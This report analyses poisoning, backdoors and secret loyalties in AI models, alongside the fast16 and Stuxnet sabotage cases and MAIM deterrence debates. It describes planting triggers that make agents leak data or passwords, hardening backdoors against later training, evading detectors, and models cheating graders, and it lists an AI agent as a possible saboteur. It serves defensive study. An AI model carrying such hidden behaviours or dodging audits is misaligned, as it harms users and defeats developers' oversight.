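Simple backdoors also work well in AI agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters to use customer-service tools or browse websites. A few poisoned demonstrations were enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared, while still doing its ordinary work. In one version, the attacker had no access to the training data, and the bad examples came from manipulated content that another AI agent encountered while collecting the data. Outsiders may therefore be able to poison agents' post-training data without access to it.

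### Unintended side effects

Training a model in one bad habit can change much more of its behaviour. In an experiment Banerjee cites, models trained only to write insecure code went on to endorse violence and declare that AI should enslave humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. An attacker who wanted a model to favour North Korea on a few subjects might similarly end up with one that praised dictators in general, which testers would soon notice.

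Banerjee doubts that side effects will stop attackers, since the narrow loyalties planted so far haven't spread to other behaviour. That seems right for simple backdoors and narrow loyalties. A full loyalty is harder to make reliable, because the attacker can't check every situation in which the model will have to use its own judgement. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that such an attacker must solve a version of the alignment problem, which means giving a model exactly the goals one intends. Even developers who control the whole training process struggle with this. An attacker could therefore hand power to a model that seems loyal but has some other hidden goal.

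The clean data around the poison also affects what a model learns. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included the name Michael. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

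The researchers' explanation is that a model needs examples both with and without the name. If Michael appears in every example, nothing in the data shows whether the German influence goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. Ordinary lists without the name show that it goes with the name. In one series of tests, a mixture with 30% poisoned data worked best, and the effect disappeared when all the data was poisoned.

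The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant, instructed only to get a passing grade, cheated on the tests that graded its work. Training on these examples alone left the model's rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, roughly where it had started. Mixing in four times as many clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% when the instruction was present but did not change it when the instruction was absent.

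A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could thus wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and unrelated data weakened it. An employee who can see the rest of the training data can therefore judge the outcome much better than a supplier who delivers one part of it.

### Whether later training removes it

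To be of lasting use, planted behaviour has to survive the rest of training and every later update.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well a backdoor survives later training. In their scenario, an attacker supplies a model to a developer, who turns it into a coding agent using only clean data. Companies do build on one another's models, as the coding-tool company Cursor did when it started Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The backdoor made the agent send a project's passwords to the attacker when it read a certain comment in the code, and at first it worked every time. The researchers also tested a version that the attacker had hardened against later training. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the backdoor still worked.

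| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. This partly agrees with older work. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, and Lamerton and Roger note that training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes hid the behaviour without removing it.

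These agents performed poorly, though. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the attacker's backdoored one solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would have known that something was wrong. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive post-training, but not that a capable attacker could supply a model that has a lasting backdoor and performs well enough to avoid suspicion.

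A weakened backdoor can still be useful. If an agent leaks passwords in 7% of the tasks where it encounters the trigger, and the tasks are independent, then 30 such tasks give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one leak. That could serve a spy who can place the trigger in many files, but it would be poorly suited to a military attack that needs an enemy's software to fail at a particular time.

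Repeated updates make it harder for an attacker to keep a backdoor working. If each update cut the backdoor's success rate to 20% of its previous level, a rate of 100% would fall to 4% after two updates. The true decline may be slower, because when Zhan and colleagues continued the same clean training, the backdoor weakened further but did not vanish. An employee could plant the behaviour again in every update, but a hacker who has lost access could not.

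An attacker who plants a full loyalty could also try to make the model protect it. Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to train the model to resist correction, for instance by behaving well whenever it detected signs that someone was trying to remove the loyalty. This would be another difficult goal to plant, and it could cause problems for the principal, who may also want to change the model later. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that protects a planted loyalty in this way.

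### What detectors can find

A developer that suspects a backdoor can examine the model's weights as well as its answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes two main methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is quick but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but needs far more computing power.

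In one TrojAI contest, the four leading detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. They did worse on a small group of models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case a detector performed at about chance. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier contest with question-answering models, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, an attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable. The developer's own fine-tuning might also help the attacker, by weakening a backdoor until the detectors miss it.

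Reese and colleagues found no sure way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model, and they call large language models an unsolved challenge. The programme didn't cover models above 7 billion parameters. Later work has tested somewhat larger ones, with mixed results.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models of up to 14 billion parameters that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to repeat parts of their poisoned training data when given certain prompts. The scanner works best if the backdoor always produces the same response, and it may miss others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports a test of whether models leak such data on their own, which did not involve running the full scanner.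 A backdoored model wrote 512 short texts freely, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of test cases, about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The defender was given the weights but not the training data. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it. Trying about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. If the trigger consisted of two of those fragments, a defender would have 576 million pairs to try.

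Two other findings give defenders some hope of detecting backdoors. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a defender may not need to find the exact phrase. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models tended to be unusually easy to persuade to break their safety rules, so a developer could notice that something is wrong even without finding the trigger.

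A determined attacker can also prepare for a known detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a rule that identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two very small models. The rule failed on backdoors designed to defeat it. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights of all eight models trained to evade the rule, so a better rule might find them, though attackers could adapt to that rule too.

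All these results may overstate how well detection works. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow dataset, which can leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models of about a billion parameters. When they mixed the quirk into the model's normal post-training instead, it was often harder to find, even though the model showed it just as strongly. A real attacker with access to post-training data would probably use this method.

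### Looking for a loyalty

A full secret loyalty may have no trigger to find, so auditors have to look for favouritism instead. Lamerton and Roger questioned each of their loyal models using five standard techniques. None of the techniques exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the cue. When the auditor knew the politician's name, asking the model directly exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

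Even that low rate is useful, because the original, untampered models produced no false alarms once the researchers had checked the answers by hand. At 10% per attempt, 30 independent questions would have a 96% chance of exposing the loyalty at least once. But questioning was much less effective on models trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples. It exposed the loyalty in at most 3% of attempts, and never in the model with the smallest share.

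Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the attacker. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three did. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, the monitor also gave its highest rating to about 2% of the harmless conversations. In a set of a million examples, that would mean about 20,000 false alarms, and a few hundred poisoned examples could be hard to spot among them. Training data can also pass screening for harmful content and still make a model behave badly.

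Banerjee nevertheless thinks that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals that arise by accident. Someone has to plant a loyalty, and there are few people it would plausibly serve. He counts about 25 who deserve the most attention, such as senior officials of rival states and the heads of AI companies. Testing each of them against 40 possible cues, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, which is manageable for a developer. Covering 2,000 insiders in the same way would take 1.6 million, which is still possible but would leave many more suspicious answers to check.

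The developer can also practise the attack by planting loyalties in its own models, learning what traces they leave and looking for the same traces elsewhere. But an attacker who knows the developer's audits can keep adjusting the poisoned data until a test model passes them. Employees are the most likely to know the audits, so a developer would benefit from keeping some of its tests secret from the people who train its models.

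A loyal model may also have to recognise its principal, whose wishes can change. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching how the model responds. This test wouldn't work on a model with an accidental goal that concerns no particular person. An attacker could make the model require a password, but the model would then ignore a principal who couldn't supply it.

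Finally, the developer can read much of what a model writes while it reasons and can deny it any private channel for messages, controls that have no equivalent for a human spy. They make a full loyalty considerably harder to hide, because the model must reason about whether to act. They are a smaller obstacle to hiding a simple backdoor, which requires no planning. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of his three conditions, and expects monitoring to become less effective as models become more capable. On present evidence, attackers can hide a simple backdoor or a narrow loyalty from many tests, but no experiment has shown that a full loyalty could stay hidden through months of work under observation.

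### Who has the skill

Planting a simple backdoor in a small open model doesn't take rare talent. Two researchers made the loyal models that evaded the audits, and most of the small team that made the 800 models for *ToxScreen* did so as part of a research fellowship. Any state or well-organised criminal group could find people able to do this.

Far fewer people could plant behaviour in a frontier model and expect it to last. They would need experience of post-training at that scale, knowledge of the other training data and the tests, and enough computing power to practise. Banerjee and Aarne rate states' technical capability as very high and insiders' as high, but they base the rating for states on zero-days and spycraft, which don't help anyone predict what a model will learn. For this part of the attack, insiders should probably rank above states. Staff who work on post-training have the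 most relevant skill, and executives mostly have to rely on them. China and the United States can find people with similar experience at their own AI companies far more easily than Russia, North Korea or Iran can.

AI systems that do research could supply much of what the others lack, which is why Banerjee expects attackers to use them. Such a system could write training examples, run hundreds of small trials and work out why most of them failed. An employee who lacks the skill would benefit most, because the company's AI research systems already work with its data and computers.

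Outsiders would gain less from AI help. A criminal group with a downloadable model could learn to plant reliable backdoors in small models. But it couldn't rehearse on the frontier model it wanted to corrupt, and it couldn't give the AI details of the developer's private data and tests unless someone stole them. A state that had already stolen both the model and those details wouldn't face these limits, so AI help would be worth more to a second-rank state with a spy inside the company than to a criminal group without one.

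No human expert knows how to give a model a broad goal and be confident that it has no other. AI researchers would have to discover this before they could help an attacker plant a full secret loyalty. Until they do, AI help will most benefit attackers who are content with a backdoor or a narrow loyalty.

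## Who would risk discovery

An attacker with the access and skill to corrupt a model must also accept some chance of being caught. The makers of fast16, malware from about 2005 built to corrupt scientific calculations, kept that chance very small. The security company SentinelOne made fast16 public only in April 2026.

### How fast16 worked

Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis from May, identifies two of fast16's targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both programs to simulate crashes and explosions, and fast16 tampered with almost none of those simulations. Its main tampering routines acted only when a simulation used certain mathematical models of high explosives and the material's density exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an imploding nuclear device.

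From that point, fast16 lowered the results that describe the pressure inside the uranium. In one version, the reduction began at nothing and grew in a straight line, on course to leave 1% of the true value at a density of 60. For a density ρ between 30 and 60, the engineers would have seen roughly

share of true value = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) ÷ 30

That gives about 97% at a density of 31 and 90% at 33, with no sudden jump to arouse suspicion. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright told the journalist Kim Zetter that a drop of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. He thinks the engineers would have blamed their design and wasted time trying to fix it. Symantec is less certain of that, because changing one result makes others inconsistent, and an expert might notice.

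Engineers who doubted a result could repeat the calculation on another computer. To prevent that from exposing the fault, fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network so that they would give the same false answer, according to SentinelOne, quoted in *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026). To limit their own risk, the makers also kept the malware from spreading outside the target's network and kept it off any computer with one of 18 security products.

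Fast16 could recognise up to ten builds of the simulation software. Its makers seem to have added an older build after a newer one, perhaps because the target's engineers had blamed the software and gone back to an earlier release. If so, somebody was still spying on the engineers while the sabotage went on. Albright believes the target was Iran, though he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. Nobody has established how much delay fast16 caused or whether its victims found it.

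### Who made it, and who gained from the disclosure

The best evidence that fast16 is American comes from a leak. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16 was on the list. The entry carried the remark "nothing to see here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover*. An instruction to leave the malware alone makes most sense if the malware belonged to the NSA or a friendly service.

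The timing also fits, since Zero Day notes that the American and Israeli makers of Stuxnet were registering web domains for it in November 2005. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that a state almost certainly made fast16, and that it was probably the United States. That seems right, but the leaked list proves only that the NSA knew of the malware, and Israel or another ally could have written it.

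The Chinese security company Antiy treats American responsibility as settled. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that SentinelOne published it in April 2026, when talks in the Middle East were close to collapse, to intimidate Iran and other opponents of the United States. Antiy points to SentinelOne's government contracts and well-connected staff.

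The date has a simpler explanation. One of SentinelOne's researchers found the malware in 2019 but couldn't decipher it until he and a colleague tried using AI years later. Antiy is also not neutral, since a SentinelOne researcher had publicly mocked its terminology. Still, the disclosure may well have suited Washington, whoever chose the date. Zetter, who doesn't share Antiy's view of the motive, also thinks the disclosure will remind Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from sabotage. Exposure after two decades appears to have done the makers very little harm.

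Antiy argues that when a structure fails years after somebody corrupted its design, investigators will first suspect the designers or the materials. Similarly, an AI developer whose new model performs poorly would probably first suspect a mistake by its own researchers, and by the time it considered sabotage, the records might be gone.

### How far a corrupted simulation resembles corrupted training

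SentinelOne called fast16 a harbinger of attacks on very expensive computing work, which includes training a frontier model. Simulations and training runs both use machines that their owners trust, and nobody knows the correct result in advance. The condition that set off fast16 also resembles a backdoor's trigger, because the software passed any test that did not simulate a nuclear implosion.

However, the makers of fast16 knew exactly which number they were changing and what the change would do. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis, describes such an operation as almost impossible without knowing virtually every detail of the target system. A saboteur who knew a training pipeline equally well still couldn't calculate what a model would learn from altered data.

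The victims also differ in how well they can check their results. Albright thinks Iran was relying on simulations because it had stopped physical tests, whereas a developer can test the finished model. But the damage to a model lasts longer. The engineers could have obtained correct results by rerunning their work on a clean machine, but moving a corrupted model to another machine doesn't fix it.

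The closest AI counterpart to fast16 would be malware that falsified the results of small experiments so that a developer abandoned a promising method. The malware would have to reach every machine where the developer's researchers might repeat the test, but its makers would not need to predict how any model learns. Fast16 is therefore better evidence that a state could slow a rival's AI research than that it could give a model a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

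### When states have chosen sabotage

A government may want something from sabotage that spying cannot give it. The aim of Stuxnet was to gain time until Iran returned to negotiations, and more information about Iran's centrifuges wouldn't have achieved that. Talks between Iran and European governments broke down in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would enrich uranium. Early the next year, officials showed President George W. Bush the results of a successful test of Stuxnet in the United States, and he authorised the operation. A Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in Iran in the autumn of 2007, and it gradually damaged centrifuges while operators saw normal readings.

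The worm went unnoticed for three years, until it spread beyond the Natanz enrichment plant and crashed other computers. Security companies then published how it worked, exposing a method that had taken years to develop, and newspapers later reported who was behind it. But Iran did not go to war over it, and Zero Day reports that the worm kept doing harm after it was discovered, because Iranian engineers now suspected sabotage whenever equipment failed.

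In 2020, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government institute that it linked to the Triton malware. This was a real penalty, but a state already under many sanctions could bear it.

Banerjee and Aarne observe that states have historically aimed sabotage at military technology or critical infrastructure, and a commercial chatbot is neither. A government is unlikely to mount an operation as costly as Stuxnet to make a chatbot slightly worse, but it might do so to delay a model that designs weapons.

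### Threatening sabotage openly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states should expect one another to sabotage AI projects, and that this expectation could keep the peace. They assume that the first state to control superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate the others. Rivals would therefore disable any project that came close, and a state that knew this would not start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each nuclear power does not attack because the other could destroy it in return.

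The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar arrangement, includes model poisoning among the milder steps. It argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

The hardest part may be seeing enough of a rival's AI work to judge its progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance that came from a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025.

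Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research should be the line no state crosses. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Their critics have the stronger case, because even with access to Anthropic's data, METR could say only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign government would have to make a similar judgement from outside the company, and whether it goes to war could depend on the result.

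Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed both sides down. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a determined state, because it forces that state to spend heavily on protection and may steer it away from the riskiest methods.

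Another objection is that the victim could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a victim could always tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution doesn't matter, because under MAIM the sabotage itself stops the project and nobody has to retaliate.

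That reply is reasonable for an attack that wrecks a training run, but not for subversion. Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. A government can advertise its general ability, but if it mentions a particular backdoor, the developer will look for it. Poisoning that makes a model slightly worse is also a poor warning, because the developer may think the result is its own mistake. A hidden backdoor in an enemy's coding assistant is useful during a war but doesn't deter anyone beforehand.

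MAIM could nevertheless make secret attacks more common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they recognise the danger of superintelligence, and a state has less to fear from exposure if other states are likely to excuse the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Many of the protections they advise against would also keep out someone planting a secret loyalty, so a developer that followed this advice would be easier to subvert as well as to sabotage.

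*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Two proposals connected with RAND avoid such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption. A saboteur would gain little by attacking a developer that could restore a clean model within days, and the developer wouldn't have to threaten anyone.

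### What each actor stands to lose

Some losses follow as soon as a developer discovers an attack, even if it never learns who was responsible. The attacker loses the planted behaviour and perhaps a hacked account that was also supplying secrets. Punishment comes only if the victim identifies the attacker. A simple way to write this is

expected loss = d × (F + a × P)

where *d* is the chance of discovery, *F* the loss that discovery brings in any case, *a* the chance that the victim then identifies the attacker, and *P* the cost of punishment.

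Suppose *d* is 50% and punishment would be ten times as bad for a state as losing its foothold in the company. For an intruder with a 60% chance of being identified, the expected loss is 3.5 times the value of the foothold. A state that only posts poisoned text on public websites has no foothold to lose. If it has a 10% chance of being identified, its expected loss is half the value of a foothold, a seventh of the intruder's. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a cautious state may choose public poisoning even though it works less reliably.

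The table gives rough judgements for each kind of actor, which draw partly on Banerjee and Aarne's profiles.

| Actor | Main cost of discovery | What reduces that cost |
|---|---|---|
| State at peace with the victim | Retaliation, sanctions, loss of a source of secrets | Doubt about who did it |
| State at war with the victim | Loss of access | It already faces attack |
| Employee or contractor | Dismissal, prison | The change may pass for a mistake |
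| Executive | Lawsuits, prosecution, loss of the company | Authority to approve unusual changes |
| Data or software supplier | Loss of customers | It can blame an intruder |
| Criminal group | Arrest, and an end to the scheme | A home country that won't extradite |
| Rival company | Lawsuits, loss of customers | The victim may have been copying its model |
| Terrorist organisation | Military retaliation, prosecution | It may want the credit |
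| Campaigner or lone researcher | Usually small, unless they broke in | Publicity helps the cause |
| AI agent | Retraining or withdrawal | The act may look like an ordinary error |

States at peace have the most to lose from discovery. A Chinese attack on an American developer, for example, could damage trade and diplomacy. Governments can still decide that sabotaging a weapons programme is worth the risk, as the makers of Stuxnet did. Criminals risk arrest for a scheme that would probably pay them less than theft.

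Employees who are caught face the consequences personally. American law on economic espionage clearly covers someone who acts for a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne think prosecutors would charge other insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they say no court has tested whether it applies to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. This legal uncertainty is unlikely to encourage many people, because they would lose their careers anyway.

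For executives, Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, which sold cars whose software cheated emissions tests. The company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over some of the cars. Like a backdoor, the software behaved well when it detected a test. A large penalty evidently does not deter people who expect to stay hidden, and an executive who can decide what auditors see has some reason to expect that.

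Campaigners are the clearest exception. Poison Fountain's members announced their campaign because they want others to join, and Pliny gained attention by describing the attack on DeepSeek R1. But a source has said that members of Poison Fountain work for AI companies, and any who do could lose their jobs if identified. A terrorist group might also welcome publicity for corrupting an American model, but its members already risk being killed or imprisoned.

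### How a victim could identify the attacker

Planted public text is easy to deny because posting it looks like normal use of the web. Suppose a developer traced a backdoor to 300 files in public code repositories. The developer could ask the hosting company who had opened the accounts, when and from where, and search for the same phrases elsewhere. These steps might not identify an attacker who had used false names and rented servers abroad. Even an identified attacker could claim the files were a joke, a research project or bad programming, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise.

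The developer might learn more from the backdoor's purpose. Flaws that appear only in software for American defence contractors suggest a military enemy of the United States. But several states fit that description, and one of them could design the poisoned data to incriminate another. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source address and date of every document they collect, which would at least preserve the evidence if the attacker later deleted the files.

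An intrusion leaves more evidence. Investigators can compare the malware, the servers it contacted and the intruders' working habits with those from earlier cases, and intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages about the operation. This evidence is becoming less reliable. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate the coding style and methods of other countries' hackers, and most tools that a criminal group buys or downloads will not identify who used them.

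State hackers also have to worry about leaks from their own side, which can expose even a technically perfect operation years later. Thieves stole the file that mentions fast16 from the NSA, and newspaper investigations in 2012 and 2019 provided much of what the public knows about Stuxnet.

The operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario both break in and plant poisoned code in public. They could deny planting the code if it were found by itself, but the break-in could expose it. They could avoid this risk by testing their poison on published filters instead of breaking in, but they would then know less about the private filters.

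Sabotage by an insider leaves few suspects. Logs should show which account changed a dataset, and ByteDance identified its intern within weeks of the alleged interference. But a careful employee could use a colleague's account or hide the change in a large batch of legitimate work. Intent can also be hard to prove, as prosecutors found when a judge overturned the espionage part of Linwei Ding's conviction.

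Sabotage is harder to attribute when it comes through a supplier. If a labelling firm delivers poisoned examples, the culprit could be the firm, one of its contractors or a hacker who altered the files before delivery. By contrast, a company that fed false answers to a rival copying its model could be fairly confident that the rival would keep quiet, since complaining would mean admitting to the copying.

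Governments do not need the level of proof that a court does. They can expel diplomats or respond with a secret attack based on intelligence they never publish. A state that relies on deniability therefore risks retaliation if the victim's spies identify it, even if the victim's engineers cannot prove it was responsible.

### What would make the risk worth taking

Greater military use of AI would raise the value of sabotage most directly. Banerjee and Aarne think it plausible that models will become central to developing weapons in the near future. If that happened, an intelligence service could justify sabotaging them on the same grounds as Stuxnet.

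A close race would also make a short delay more valuable. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. An attack that delayed the leading American developers by three months would have halved that gap, but would hardly have mattered against a lead of five years. AI Frontiers describes how fear could also lead each side to strike first because it expects the other to do so, especially if it thinks that one breakthrough could decide the race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models.

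A government already under attack has much less reason for restraint, because it has less to fear from sanctions and retaliation. It also has less need for subtle methods. The United States and Israel, which once slowed Iran's nuclear programme with hidden code, bombed its nuclear sites openly in 2026. A country at war with an AI power might prefer to openly attack data centres, if it could reach them, than to secretly sabotage training.

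A poisoned model takes months to reach users, so a government that wanted a backdoor ready for a war would have to plant it in peacetime, when discovery would do the government the most harm and might help start the war. Leaders would be most tempted during a long crisis, once they thought war was likely anyway.
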